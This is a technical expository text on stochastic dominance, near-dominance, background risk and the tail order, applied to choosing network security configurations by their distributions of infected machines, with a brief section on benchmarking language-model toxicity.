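Some members of the set may not be worth choosing. J always loses 10 machines, and K loses none or all 20 with equal chance. Suppose that N loses 1 machine with probability 1/4, 11 with probability 1/2 and 20 with probability 1/4. Neither J nor K first-order dominates N, so N stays in the set. But an operator who tossed a coin to choose between J and K would lose 0, 10 or 20 machines with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and this distribution dominates N. The expected disutility of the coin toss is the average of J's and K's, so J and K cannot both be worse than N under any disutility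 function that never decreases.

The set can also stay large because a single unusual disutility function can keep a configuration in it. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, give an example with gains, where the choice is between a 0.99 chance of a million dollars and one dollar for certain. Neither option dominates, even in the second-order sense, because someone with no use for more than one dollar would take the certain dollar. *Multivariate Almost Stochastic Dominance* calls such utility functions "pathological" and notes that they can make second-order dominance too restrictive in practice.

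### The violation ratio

Leshno and Levy proposed *almost stochastic dominance*, or near-dominance, which tolerates a small enough crossing. Let V be the area between two configurations' exceedance curves where the first configuration's curve is higher, which counts against it, and let W be the area where its curve is lower. The *violation ratio* is V/(V + W). The first configuration near-dominates the second at level ε, a number between 0 and 1/2, if this ratio is at most ε.

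Leshno and Levy proved that, for outcomes within a bounded range, this condition holds exactly when the first configuration is at least as good for everyone whose marginal disutility varies by a factor of at most 1/ε − 1. Marginal disutility is the slope of d, or the harm done by one more unit of loss.

The argument resembles the proof for first-order dominance, which weights each difference in exceedance probability by the rise in d. Suppose the slope of d is always between a and b. The area V then adds at most bV to the first configuration's expected disutility, and the area W subtracts at least aW. The first configuration therefore cannot be worse if bV ≤ aW, or equivalently if b/a is at most W/V, which equals (1 / violation ratio) − 1. This limit cannot be raised, because if b/a exceeds W/V, the first configuration is worse under a disutility function with slope b wherever its curve is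 higher and slope a everywhere else.

In the malware simulation, the areas for and against configuration 2 were 1,417 and 19 (in thousandths of a machine). The violation ratio is 19/1,436, or 1.3 per cent, and W/V is about 75. On these counts, anyone should prefer configuration 2 unless one extra infected machine matters to them more than about 75 times as much as another. To prefer configuration 1, an operator would have to care, say, 80 times as much about each of the first ten machines as about each later one. With d(x) = log x, the extra machine that matters most between 2 and 20 machines matters only about 8 times as much as the one that matters least.

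Configuration 2 can also be better for people outside this group. Suppose each infected machine costs $1,000, and any outbreak of more than 5 machines also requires a $100,000 emergency team. The sixth machine then costs 101 times as much as any other. Configuration 2 needs the team in 6 more runs per thousand, which adds $600 to its average cost, but it averages 1.398 fewer infected machines, which saves $1,398.

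Near-dominance can also rank M above J. M usually loses 5 machines, but with probability 0.01 an attacker takes over its central server and it loses all 20. The area against M is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and the area in its favour is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so the violation ratio is 2.0 per cent and the factor is 49.5. If the probability of a takeover were one in a million, the factor would be about 500,000.

Near-dominance becomes ordinary first-order dominance as ε approaches 0, and a comparison of means as ε approaches 1/2. So if two configurations have different means, the one with the lower mean near-dominates the other at some ε below 1/2. Guo, Wong and Zhu warn that even a very small difference between two distributions can produce near-dominance, so a claim of near-dominance means little without a value of ε.

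### Which preferences count as extreme

Leshno and Levy wanted a rule that would suit "most" decision makers, and they applied it to long-term investment. In their example, the violation ratio of stocks over bonds shrinks towards zero as the number of investment periods grows, which supports the common advice to hold more stocks over a long horizon. The economist Paul Samuelson had objected to that advice because, if returns are independent from period to period, an investor whose utility is a power of wealth and who prefers bonds for one period prefers them for any number of periods. Near-dominance excludes such investors because the slope of a power function varies without limit. Leshno and Levy concede that calling these investors extreme is "rather subjective".

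Near-dominance leaves out some preferences that are ordinary in security. If a service stops once more than a certain number of machines are down, the disutility function has one step and is otherwise flat, so its slope varies by an infinite factor. The operator with ten spare machines has a disutility function of this kind and prefers J to M. The ranking of M above J therefore does not apply to someone with a good reason to fear the takeover. An operator should check for such thresholds before relying on near-dominance.

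### A flaw in the second-order version

Leshno and Levy also defined a version for risk-averse people. It limits how much the *curvature* of d varies, meaning the rate at which its slope rises. Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013), in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, showed with a counterexample that the theorem for this version is false. Restated as losses, it compares two configurations:

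| Configuration | Possible losses (probability) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 (1/4), 3 (3/4) | 2.25 |
| Q | 2 (3/4), 4 (1/4) | 2.5 |

Under the original definition, P near-dominates Q with a ratio of 1/5, so P should be at least as good for everyone whose curvature varies by a factor of at most 4. This fails for a disutility function with slope 1 at zero, curvature 4 between losses of 1 and 2.5, and curvature 1 elsewhere. Its values at losses of 0, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 5.5, 13.125 and 22.125. The expected disutility is then 9.84 for P and 9.66 for Q, so Q is better.

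The original definition measures areas between cumulative distribution functions, but the proof for second-order dominance showed that curvature weights the expected excess e(t). Tzeng and colleagues therefore measure the violation between the two e(t) curves and also require that the preferred option's mean be no higher. P has the higher expected excess at thresholds between 1 and 2.5, which accounts for 3/8 of the area between the curves. P is therefore sure to be at least as good only if curvature varies by a factor of at most 5/3.

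Guo, Zhu and colleagues explain in *A Note on Almost Stochastic Dominance* that the repaired definition has the link to expected utility that the original lacks, but loses the original's hierarchy of orders, in which first-order near-dominance implies second-order near-dominance. For example, M near-dominates J in the first-order sense with a ratio of 2.0 per cent, but the repaired second-order ratio is 4.1 per cent for losses between 5 and 20 machines.

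The repaired ratio also depends on the range of losses. If the range starts at 0 instead of 5, the ratio for M and J falls to 1.4 per cent, because M's advantage in the mean continues at every threshold below 5. Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024), in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*, point out that if the means differ and the range has no limit, the area between the curves is infinite and the ratio does not exist. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* (2020) proposes another second-order version, which also excludes extremely risk-averse people.

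### Orders between first and second

Near-dominance allows a violation anywhere in the distribution. Müller, Scarsini, Tsetlin and Winkler (2017) introduced a family of orders that limit violations more strictly among the worst outcomes. Azmoodeh and Hür (2023) describe these orders for gains in *Generalized Families of Fractional Stochastic Dominance*. For losses, we choose a number γ between 0 and 1 and compare the exceedance curves to the right of each threshold t. One configuration dominates another if, for every t, the area between the curves where its own curve is higher is at most γ times the area where its curve is lower. Setting γ = 0 gives first-order dominance, and γ = 1 gives second-order dominance.

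The ranking holds for everyone to whom each unit of loss matters at most 1/γ times as much as any later unit. Later units can matter more than earlier ones by any factor. Unlike second-order dominance, this covers some people with mixed attitudes to risk, such as those who buy insurance but also gamble.

Configuration 2 in the malware simulation meets the condition with γ = 19/1,417, or about 1.3 per cent. Everyone should prefer it unless some machine matters more than about 75 times as much to them as a later one. Those who should prefer it include the operator with ten spare machines, whom near-dominance excluded. M does not dominate J for any γ, because all the area between the curves above 10 machines counts against M. Under these orders, therefore, a better average never outweighs a worse worst case.

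No γ below 1 can rank two different distributions with equal means, such as J and K. Azmoodeh and Hür overcome this limit by letting γ vary with the threshold. For losses, such a rule can be strict when it compares only large outbreaks and more lenient once smaller ones are included.

### Third-order dominance

An additional assumption about risk aversion may rank pairs that second-order dominance leaves unranked. *Third-order dominance*, the subject of a 1970 paper by G. A. Whitmore, assumes that the curvature of d never falls as the loss grows. Uncertainty then adds at least as much harm to a large loss as to a small one. For instance, an even chance of losing one machine more or one fewer adds at least as much harm to a loss of 15 machines as to a loss of 5. Anyone who becomes more risk-averse as they become poorer meets this condition.

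One configuration third-order dominates another if its mean loss is no higher and its average squared excess over a threshold t is no higher for every t and lower for some t. This criterion ranks C and D, which have the same mean and variance. C loses 9 machines with probability 0.9 and 19 with probability 0.1, while D loses 11 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1.

| Threshold t | Average squared excess, C | Average squared excess, D |
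|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 109 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 34 | 32.4 |
| 9 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 11 | 6.4 | 0 |

D dominates C, because the unlikely outcome is a very large loss under C and a very small one under D. But an operator with nine spare machines would choose C, because losses exceed the spares by an average of 1 machine under C and 1.8 under D. This operator is risk-averse, but the disutility function bends only at 9 machines, so it does not meet the third-order assumption. Tzeng and colleagues extend near-dominance to third and higher orders, and their extension relies on the same kind of assumption.

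### How large a violation is acceptable

No theorem determines ε. Leshno and Levy say that it is set subjectively and suggest estimating it by experiment. Researchers would offer people two options, neither of which dominates the other, and gradually raise the best prize in one until, say, 95 per cent chose it. The violation ratio at that point would estimate the acceptable ε. *Economically relevant preferences for all observed epsilon* (Levy, Leshno and Leibovitch, 2010) used the choices of 400 people to determine which preferences occur in practice, and found that the size of the outcomes hardly affected the results.

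Huang, Kan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Critical Parameter in Almost Stochastic Dominance from Insurance Deductibles*, used real purchases of car-theft insurance instead. A low deductible means a higher premium but a smaller loss after a theft. Someone who chooses a low deductible when a high one would cost less on average rejects a near-dominant option, so an ε that suits this person must be below that option's violation ratio. Huang and colleagues estimated the following upper bounds on ε for policyholders who chose a low deductible. The last column converts each bound into the factor by which marginal disutility may vary.

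| Share of these policyholders covered | Upper bound on ε | Factor 1/ε − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.0014 | 713 |
| 99% | 0.0405 | 24 |
| 95% | 0.0732 | 13 |

Near-dominance that suited all of them would be almost as strict as ordinary dominance. By these figures, the ratios of 1.3 per cent for the malware configurations and 2.0 per cent for M and J are low enough for 99 per cent of them to agree, but too high for all of them to agree. It is doubtful that the figures apply to security, because a stolen car is a limited loss to its owner, whereas an outbreak can stop a service on which many people depend. If the remaining 1 per cent includes the hospital that the network serves, the agreement of the other 99 per cent is a poor reason to choose M.

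### Stretching the loss scale

Converting losses to a different scale can change the violation ratio, even when the conversion keeps their order and so preserves first-order dominance. For example, if damage grows with the square of the number of infected machines, measuring losses by damage instead of machines raises the ratio for M and J from 2.0 to 3.9 per cent. This dependence on scale is reasonable if the unit is meaningful, because the ratio limits how much more one unit may matter than another. It is a serious problem for severity scores, where the distance between two levels is arbitrary.

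del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2018), in *Some Indices to Measure Departures from Stochastic Order*, discuss three measures that stay the same however one stretches the scale. The table applies them to configuration 2's advantage in the malware simulation.

| Measure | Meaning for configuration 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile index | Share of levels at which its quantile is higher than configuration 1's | 1.4% |
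| Independent-sampling index | Chance that a random run of it infects more machines than a random run of configuration 1 | 25.9% |
| Contamination index | Largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions that counts against it | 0.6% |

The contamination index has two other interpretations. If we drop the 6 largest of configuration 2's 1,000 outbreaks and the 6 smallest of configuration 1's, configuration 2 dominates in what remains. The index is also the lowest chance, across all couplings of the two configurations, that configuration 2 has the larger outbreak. The independent-sampling index is useful for predicting individual outbreaks, but it does not measure distance from dominance. For example, it is 1/3 for G against H, even though G dominates H.

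The quantile index goes back to Francis Galton, who used it in 1876 to answer a question from Charles Darwin about two samples of 15 measurements. Galton sorted both samples, compared them rank by rank and found the order reversed in only two pairs. This is weaker evidence than Galton thought, because two or fewer reversals would occur with probability 3/16 even if the samples came from the same distribution.

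Because these measures ignore distances, they do not show how bad the exceptions are. For M against J, all three equal 1 per cent, whether a takeover of the central server infects 11 machines or all 20. The violation ratio is 0.2 per cent for 11 machines and 2.0 per cent for 20. It is therefore usually more informative for losses in machines or money.

### Testing for near-dominance

Near-dominance is easier to establish from a sample than strict dominance. A tiny chance of an unusual outcome can break strict dominance without showing up in the sample, but it hardly changes the violation ratio when losses fall within a bounded range. Baíllo and colleagues therefore test the null hypothesis that the ratio is at least ε. Rejecting it supports near-dominance at that value of ε.

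The test estimates the ratio from the difference between the means and the total area between the cumulative distribution functions. For the malware data, these are 1.398 and 1.436 machines, and the ratio is (1 − 1.398/1.436)/2, or 1.3 per cent. To see how much this estimate might vary, the test uses the *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the observed data with replacement and recalculates the ratio for each. It rejects the null hypothesis if the original estimate is far enough below ε. Baíllo and colleagues prove that the method is reliable for large samples and check it on simulated and real data.

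A rough calculation for the malware data gives an upper 95 per cent limit of about 4 per cent for the ratio. It uses a normal approximation instead of the bootstrap and assumes that any violation lies below 10 machines. After allowing for sampling error, the data support configuration 2 only for people to whom no machine matters more than about 23 times as much as another, rather than 75 times.

Song and Sun (2025), in *Almost Dominance*, construct bootstrap confidence intervals for the size of the violation, so the analyst doesn't have to fix ε in advance. They mainly study income inequality but extend the method to stochastic dominance. When they compared UK income distributions across years, the estimated violations were small and the intervals narrow, which suggests near-dominance in a related order that compares incomes by rank.

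### Comparing language models

Researchers have also used near-dominance to compare language models. In work first posted in 2023, Nitsure and colleagues measured the toxicity of five open models' responses to about 20,000 prompts, half of them toxic, using ten responses per prompt and six toxicity scores. A single ε that ranks many models consistently is hard to find, so they ranked each model by its average violation ratio against the others. (Their ratio squares the gaps between quantiles, so the factor 1/ε − 1 does not apply to it.) MosaicML's MPT 30b ranked as the least toxic, and among the three Llama 2 models, the larger ones were more toxic. In *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) extended the method to compare models on several scores without first combining them into one. This keeps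 information about how the scores vary together.

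## How background risk can create a ranking

Configuration J always loses 10 of the network's 20 machines. Configuration M usually loses 5, but with probability 0.01 an attacker takes over its central server and it loses all 20. Neither configuration first-order dominates the other. An operator with ten spare machines prefers J because the spares always cover J's loss, but that reason no longer holds if the spares also have to replace machines that fail at the organisation's other offices.

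Losses at the other offices are a *background risk* if they add to the loss from the outbreak and are independent of both the outbreak and the choice of configuration. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 machines, so that the chance of losing more than z machines elsewhere is e^(−z/5). (Losses need not be whole numbers here.)

| Total loss greater than | Probability under J | Probability under M |
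|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 37.4% |
| 15 | 36.8% | 14.4% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 30 | 1.83% | 0.80% |
| 40 | 0.25% | 0.11% |

M now first-order dominates J. The ten spares never cover the total loss under J, but they cover it about 63 per cent of the time under M. For limits above 20 machines, the probability that the total loss exceeds the limit falls by the same factor under both options with each additional machine, so M keeps its advantage however high the limit.

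A background risk can create a ranking where there was none. By the coupling argument for first-order dominance, adding an independent risk preserves any existing ranking, including one that an earlier background risk created.

### Why the crossing disappears

Without the background risk, M's exceedance probability is 0.99 lower than J's between 5 and 10 machines and 0.01 higher between 10 and 20. The background risk Z replaces this gap with an average over nearby losses. If f is the density of Z, the gap at a total loss of s is

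S_{J+Z}(s) − S_{M+Z}(s) = ∫ [S_J(t) − S_M(t)] f(s − t) dt.

If f were constant over the relevant range, this would be proportional to the difference between the means, which favours M. The sign also stays the same if f varies only a little. Tarsney proves that one option dominates if the area in its favour, divided by the area against it, exceeds the largest factor by which f varies over any span as wide as the gap. For M the areas are 4.95 and 0.1, so f may vary by a factor of up to 49.5. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The exponential density fails it, because it jumps up from zero at zero.)

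The same factor of 49.5 limited how much marginal disutility could vary under near-dominance. The two limits agree because an operator who also faces Z should judge a loss of x by the average of d(x + Z). Even if d has a single step, this average rises gradually, and its slope varies by at most the same factor as f. Near-dominance had to exclude operators with sharp thresholds, but enough background risk smooths out those thresholds.

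### The theorems

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) prove in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that independent background risk can create a first-order ranking between any two distributions with different finite means. For losses X and Y, some independent background risk Z makes X + Z first-order dominate Y + Z if and only if X has the lower mean. For a finite list of options with different means and finite moments, a single Z can rank the whole list by mean.

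By their second theorem, if X and Y have equal means and finite variances, and X has the smaller variance, some independent Z makes X + Z second-order dominate Y + Z. For example, C loses 9 machines with probability 0.9 and 19 with probability 0.1, while another configuration loses 5 or 15 with equal chance. Both have a mean loss of 10. Second-order dominance does not rank them because C has the smaller variance but the larger worst loss. Adding a suitable independent background risk to both makes C dominate the other configuration. C and D have the same mean and variance, so no background risk can rank them by first- or second-order dominance.

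The first theorem also supports scoring risks by damage × likelihood. Someone who keeps a risk register may want a score that adds up across independent risks and never favours a dominated option. Pomatto and colleagues show that the mean is the only such score, apart from the choice of unit, if the score must be finite for every distribution with finite moments. If X has a lower mean than Y, some independent Z makes X + Z dominate Y + Z, so the score of X + Z is no higher than that of Y + Z. Subtracting the score of Z from both leaves X with a score no higher than Y's. This argument applies only to someone who needs the scores to add up.

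To prove the first theorem, they start with very wide normal noise. Because the whole area of the gap equals the difference between the means, wide noise gives the averaged gap the right sign over a large middle region. Far out in the tails, however, a normal density changes by large factors over short distances, so the sign can still be wrong. They correct this with a random number N of extra terms:

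Z = W + U₁ + U₂ + … + U_N.

W is the normal noise, and N is usually zero. The extra terms are distributed so that they offset the errors that W leaves. The first extra term introduces a smaller error, which a second, less likely term offsets, and so on. Z can be as close to normal as one likes, provided W is wide enough, but it needs the thicker tails that the extra terms supply.

### How much background risk is enough

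Pomatto and colleagues calculate how much noise makes accepting a small gamble dominate refusing it. The noise in these examples is about 98 to 99 per cent normal, so the required amounts are large. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for noise with thicker tails, such as the *Laplace distribution*, which is two exponential tails back to back. The last column of the table uses this formula.

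| Gamble at equal odds | Standard deviation, nearly normal noise | Standard deviation, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| win $12 or lose $10 | $3,525 | $85 |
| win $100 or lose $50 | $4,551 | $147 |

The formula uses an index of riskiness R, which for a gamble with gain X is the positive solution of

E[e^(−X/R)] = 1.

Accepting the gamble stochastically dominates rejecting it if the density of the background risk falls no faster than e^(−z/R) as the loss z grows. R is proportional to the stakes. When the average gain is small, R is roughly the variance divided by twice that gain, so a close decision requires more background risk than a clear one.

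Choosing M over J saves 5 machines with probability 0.99 and loses 10 more with probability 0.01, which gives R = 2.2 machines. An exponential background loss with a mean of 2.2 machines is therefore enough to make M dominate J.

In the malware simulation, configuration 2 has the lower mean, but the curves cross among the small outbreaks. If we take the counts as exact and apply the averaging formula, configuration 2 dominates once a Laplace background has a standard deviation of about 3.2 machines. But a Laplace background includes negative losses, which are gains. If the other losses can never be negative, a total of 4 machines or fewer remains possible only under configuration 1, so configuration 2 cannot dominate. An exponential background with a mean of 50 machines shrinks the largest gap against configuration 2 from 0.6 percentage points to less than 0.04, but no background without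 gains can remove it. Background losses alone can remove a crossing caused by a bad worst case, as with M, but removing a crossing among small losses also requires the possibility of large gains, such as unexpected revenue.

Pomatto and colleagues also construct a single background risk that creates a ranking for every pair of gambles whose outcomes lie within a given range and whose means differ by at least a given amount. For losses between 0 and 20 machines and means at least 1 apart, a standard deviation of 3,000 machines is enough. The operator then needs to know only which mean is lower and roughly by how much, but that standard deviation is 150 times the size of the network.

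### The need for thick tails

With purely normal background risk, M never dominates J. M has the larger worst loss, so for large enough r the average of e^(rx) is higher under M. Adding an independent background risk Z multiplies both averages by E[e^(rZ)]. If that number is finite, as it always is for a normal distribution, the average of this rising function is still higher under M, so M cannot dominate. M can dominate only if the background risk has tails thick enough to make E[e^(rZ)] infinite for some r.

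This requirement limits the unanimity that the theorem provides. An operator with disutility e^(x/2) has an expected disutility of 148 for J and 232 for M, and so prefers J. Adding the exponential background risk with a mean of 5 makes both expected disutilities infinite, so the operator can no longer use them to rank J and M. Pomatto and colleagues reply that one can consider only disutility functions that are bounded or grow no faster than a polynomial. Such a function can match e^(x/2) over any finite range, and an operator who uses it does prefer M under the background risk. The reply is reasonable for an organisation, because its possible losses are finite.

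But finite losses can prevent strict dominance. If the other offices have 500 machines between them, for example, a total loss above 510 is possible only under M. Mu and colleagues show that a cap on what the decision maker can lose removes the need for thick tails. Suppose the firm goes bankrupt once its losses exceed their expected level under J by the value of 1,000 machines. Normally distributed background risk with a standard deviation of 48 machines is then enough to make M dominate. However, this ranking covers only the firm's own losses, not the total harm.

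Tarsney argues that thick tails are hard to avoid when we don't know the right distribution. Someone unsure which of several distributions describes the background should average them, and the average inherits the thickest tail among them. Even a small probability that the tail is exponential is enough to make the average's tail at least that thick. This argument works for quantities with no known upper limit, but an office can't lose more machines than it has.

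### Dominance as a complete theory of choice

Tarsney claims that any undominated option is permissible. On its own, this rule is very lenient, since it allows someone to prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 lives to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. He argues that background risk makes the rule much stricter for anyone who cares about the total amount of value in the world, because that total is extremely uncertain.

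In one of his examples, an option saves two lives with probability p, causes one death with probability 0.5 and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25. He adds a Laplace background that stays within 500 lives of its centre 95 per cent of the time, a spread he considers implausibly narrow. With this background, the option dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2523, so following the theory leads to almost the same choices as maximising expected value.

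Expected value and stochastic dominance stop agreeing when the expected value depends on a tiny probability of a huge payoff. If the option can save 2,000 lives instead of two, its expected value is positive from p = 0.00025, but it dominates only from about 0.0030, twelve times as high. A larger payoff does not remove this obstacle, because a payoff with probability p can raise the chance of reaching any given total by at most p, whatever its size. If the option's likely loss lowers any of these chances by more than p, the option cannot dominate. A wider background lowers the probability needed for dominance but never brings it to zero. Tarsney considers this an advantage, because the theory never requires anyone to give up a sure benefit for an almost impossible one.

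The same leniency is less desirable in security. Suppose an operator can give up one machine for certain to remove a probability p of a catastrophe. If the background risk follows a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of about 1,400 machines, dominance requires the sacrifice only if p is above about 1 in 1,000, no matter how bad the catastrophe is. If the catastrophe is a hospital shutdown with a one-in-a-million chance, the theory permits the operator either to give up the machine or to keep it.

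Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave options unranked whenever neither dominates the other, and would use dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. This section needs only the more modest reading that Tarsney offers, in which people who already accept expected-utility theory keep it and treat the effect of background risk as an addition.

A second objection is that the ranking can depend on events the choice cannot affect. If Tarsney is right, whether to take a risk on Earth can depend on how uncertain we are about life in distant galaxies. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson raises a similar "Egyptology objection" against theories under which tiny probabilities of vast value cannot determine a choice. According to *Summary*, an online précis of his paper, such theories make moral decisions depend on events those decisions cannot affect, including events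 in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson's principle of Background Independence requires that adding the same outcome to both options leave their ranking unchanged. Dominance satisfies this principle when the added outcome is fixed, because it only shifts both distributions, but adding an uncertain outcome can make dominance rank options it previously left unranked.

Tarsney answers with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being in his universe, who can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Then Methuselah learns that a box will later add or subtract a random and probably much larger number of years. Choosing the sure 100 years no longer guarantees him anything, and the gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching any given total. The operator with ten spare machines is in the same position once other offices draw on the spares.

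The reply works only for someone who cares about the combined outcome of the gamble and the background risk. Mu and colleagues show that, with realistic background risk, nobody can refuse small favourable gambles while also respecting dominance and taking the background into account. They cite a survey of an American bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, in which 71 per cent turned down an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. Laplace background risk with a standard deviation of $7,785 is enough to make accepting the gamble dominant, and these clients' investments probably fluctuate by more than that. They apparently judged the gamble in isolation, which economists call *narrow framing*. An operator whose manager looks only at one network has a personal reason to do the same, but the organisation's owners do not, because they bear the total loss.

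### Additive losses and shared attackers

The total loss must also be all that matters, and it must be the simple sum of the separate losses. Suppose two sites can each run the whole service. Losing all 20 machines at one site is harmless, while losing 10 at each may stop the service, even though both total 20. Losses don't simply add up if one incident ties up the response team and makes the next one worse.

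The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because one attacker or one flaw in shared software can cause losses in several offices at once. Suppose M and the exponential background keep the same distributions, but the attacker who takes over M's central server also causes the worst 1 per cent of losses elsewhere. The chance of losing more than 40 machines in total rises from 0.11 per cent to 1 per cent under M and stays at 0.25 per cent under J. M no longer dominates J, even though M's mean total loss is unchanged.

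If the losses under both configurations always rise and fall in step with the background, the background risk creates no rankings. Each quantile of the total is then the outbreak's quantile plus the background's, and the background's is the same under both configurations, so it cancels in the comparison.

An operator can often deal with a shared cause by counting everything it destroys as part of the configuration's own loss. The background then includes only unrelated losses. In the table, the loss from a takeover of M's server includes the machines it destroys elsewhere, and J is assumed to carry no such risk.

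| Extra machines lost elsewhere in a takeover | Mean loss under M | Mean exponential background needed for M to dominate J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.15 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 6.15 | 45 |
| 500 | 10.15 | none is enough |

In the last row J has the lower mean, so a background risk can only create a ranking in J's favour. The decision therefore depends on a takeover's effects outside the network, which a simulation of the network alone cannot show.

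The background risk must also be independent of the choice. If attackers who find one network well defended move on to another office's network, improving the first raises losses at the second. The operator then has to compare total losses under each configuration, including losses from the attacks that configuration diverts.

Fires, exchange rates and ordinary changes in sales are better candidates for an independent background risk, once the operator has converted all losses into money. If a firm's annual profit varies by millions of dollars, these risks are probably large enough to justify ranking small outbreaks by their mean cost. But the required background risk grows in proportion to the stakes, and an attack that could bankrupt the firm may well be larger than all its other risks combined.

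## Ranking by the worst outcomes

Without a suitable background risk, dominance does not rank J, which always loses 10 machines, against M, which usually loses 5 but has a 1 per cent chance of losing all 20. The operator still has to choose, and Rass and colleagues propose a rule for such cases that gives absolute priority to the worst outcomes. The rule goes back to Rass's report on protecting critical infrastructure, *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015), and its name, the *tail order*, comes from Bürgin's thesis, *Distribution-Valued Games* (2020).

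### Comparing high powers of the loss

The k-th moment of a loss X is E[Xᵏ], the average of its k-th power. The tail order places one configuration above another if its k-th moment is no higher for all sufficiently large k, even if it is higher for some smaller k. Losses must not be negative, because a guaranteed gain of 1, written as a loss of −1, has moments that alternate between −1 and 1, and the rule could not compare it with a guaranteed loss of zero. Rass and colleagues avoid this problem by shifting every loss to at least 1.

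With finitely many possible losses, the rule is much simpler than it looks. List the losses as c₁ > c₂ > … > cₙ, and let their probabilities be p₁, …, pₙ under the first configuration and q₁, …, qₙ under the second. The second configuration's k-th moment minus the first's is

c₁ᵏ [(q₁ − p₁) + (q₂ − p₂)(c₂/c₁)ᵏ + … + (qₙ − pₙ)(cₙ/c₁)ᵏ].

Each ratio in the brackets is below 1, so its k-th power shrinks towards zero as k grows. For large k only q₁ − p₁ matters, and the configuration with the lower probability of the worst loss ranks higher. If those probabilities are equal, the first term disappears and the same argument applies to the second-worst loss. This is a *lexicographic* order, like that of words in a dictionary, where the next letter matters only when the earlier ones agree.

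J ranks above M because the probability of losing 20 machines is 0 under J and 0.01 under M. In the malware simulation, configuration 2 ranks higher because the malware infected all 20 machines in only 10 runs, compared with 37 for the other configuration. The counts for smaller outbreaks don't affect this ranking.

The moments can take some time to settle. The next two loss distributions differ at every possible loss.

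| Loss (machines) | Probability, first option | Probability, second option |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5999 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The first option has the higher moments from k = 1 to 7, mainly because it is more likely to lose 10 machines. The second option has the higher moments from k = 8 to 15, because of its chance of losing 15. From k = 16 onwards, the first option again has the higher moments because of its 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 20, so it ranks lower.

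For continuous losses with smooth densities and the same maximum, the ranking depends first on their densities at that maximum. If these are equal, the loss whose density falls more steeply towards the maximum ranks lower, because it has more probability just below the maximum. Higher derivatives settle any further ties.

### Agreement with stochastic dominance

The tail order never contradicts first-order or second-order dominance. Every power xᵏ is an increasing, convex function of a non-negative loss, so it is among the disutility functions that must agree under both criteria. If one configuration dominates another in either sense, none of its moments is higher than the other's.

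Building xᵏ out of hinges, as in the proof for second-order dominance, also shows how the moments depend on the expected excess. For k ≥ 2,

E[Xᵏ] = k(k − 1) ∫₀^∞ tᵏ⁻² e(t) dt.

If e(t) is never higher for one configuration than for another, and is lower at some threshold, then it is lower over an interval of thresholds because e(t) is continuous. Every moment from the second onwards is therefore strictly lower, so a dominant configuration always ranks strictly higher. As k grows, the factor tᵏ⁻² gives more weight to high thresholds, so the worst outcomes come to decide the ranking.

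The tail order also agrees with third-order dominance, because for k ≥ 2 the curvature of xᵏ never falls as x rises. For example, both place D above C.

In the malware simulation, the tail order agrees with the second-order ranking, so that example does not show whether anyone should follow the tail order when dominance gives no ranking. The four configurations from the first section are a better test. The tail order ranks them B, D, A, C, by their worst losses of 6, 11, 15 and 19 machines, while second-order dominance leaves A and D unranked. D loses 11 machines nine times in ten and has twice A's mean loss, but the tail order places A below D because A has a one-in-ten chance of losing 15.

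### No chance is small enough to ignore

Suppose one configuration is certain to lose 19 machines. Another loses all 20 with probability 0.001 and 1 otherwise, so its mean loss is 1.019 machines. The tail order still ranks the first configuration as better.

The k-th moments are 19ᵏ for the certain loss and 0.001 × 20ᵏ + 0.999 for the gamble. The gamble's moment is lower up to k = 134, where it is 97 per cent of the other. At k = 135 it is 1.7 per cent higher, and it remains higher for all larger k. An operator with disutility xᵏ would therefore reject the gamble only from k = 135, where losing 20 machines is about 1,017 times as bad as losing 19. If the chance of losing 20 were one in a million, the reversal would come at k = 270. For any fixed k, the operator would accept the gamble if that chance were small enough. The tail order is not tied to a fixed k, so it ranks the gamble as worse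 however small the chance is.

Rass and colleagues reach the same conclusion about outcomes known in advance, such as fines: a fixed loss is preferred to a random one whenever it is below the random loss's maximum. A firm that followed this rule would pay $19 million to eliminate a one-in-a-million chance of losing $20 million. The ranking of J and M is less strange, because the moments already reverse at k = 7, but it would be the same if the takeover of M's server had a probability of one in a billion.

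### The axiom that fails

No disutility function can reproduce the tail order when there are three or more possible losses. Expected-utility theory derives such a function from axioms about preferences, and the tail order violates one of them, *continuity*. If option A is better than B, and B is better than C, continuity requires that a gamble between A and C be better than B once the chance of C is small enough. Losing 1 machine is better than losing 19, which is better than losing 20. But the tail order ranks any gamble between losing 1 and losing 20 below a sure loss of 19, however small the chance of losing 20.

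Bürgin makes the same point in terms of limits. The gamble ranks below a certain loss of 19 machines as long as there is any chance of losing 20, however small. It ranks above only in the limit, when that chance is zero and the loss is 1 machine for certain.

When there are finitely many possible losses, the order satisfies the other usual axioms: it ranks every pair of options, it is transitive, and mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportions does not change which is better.

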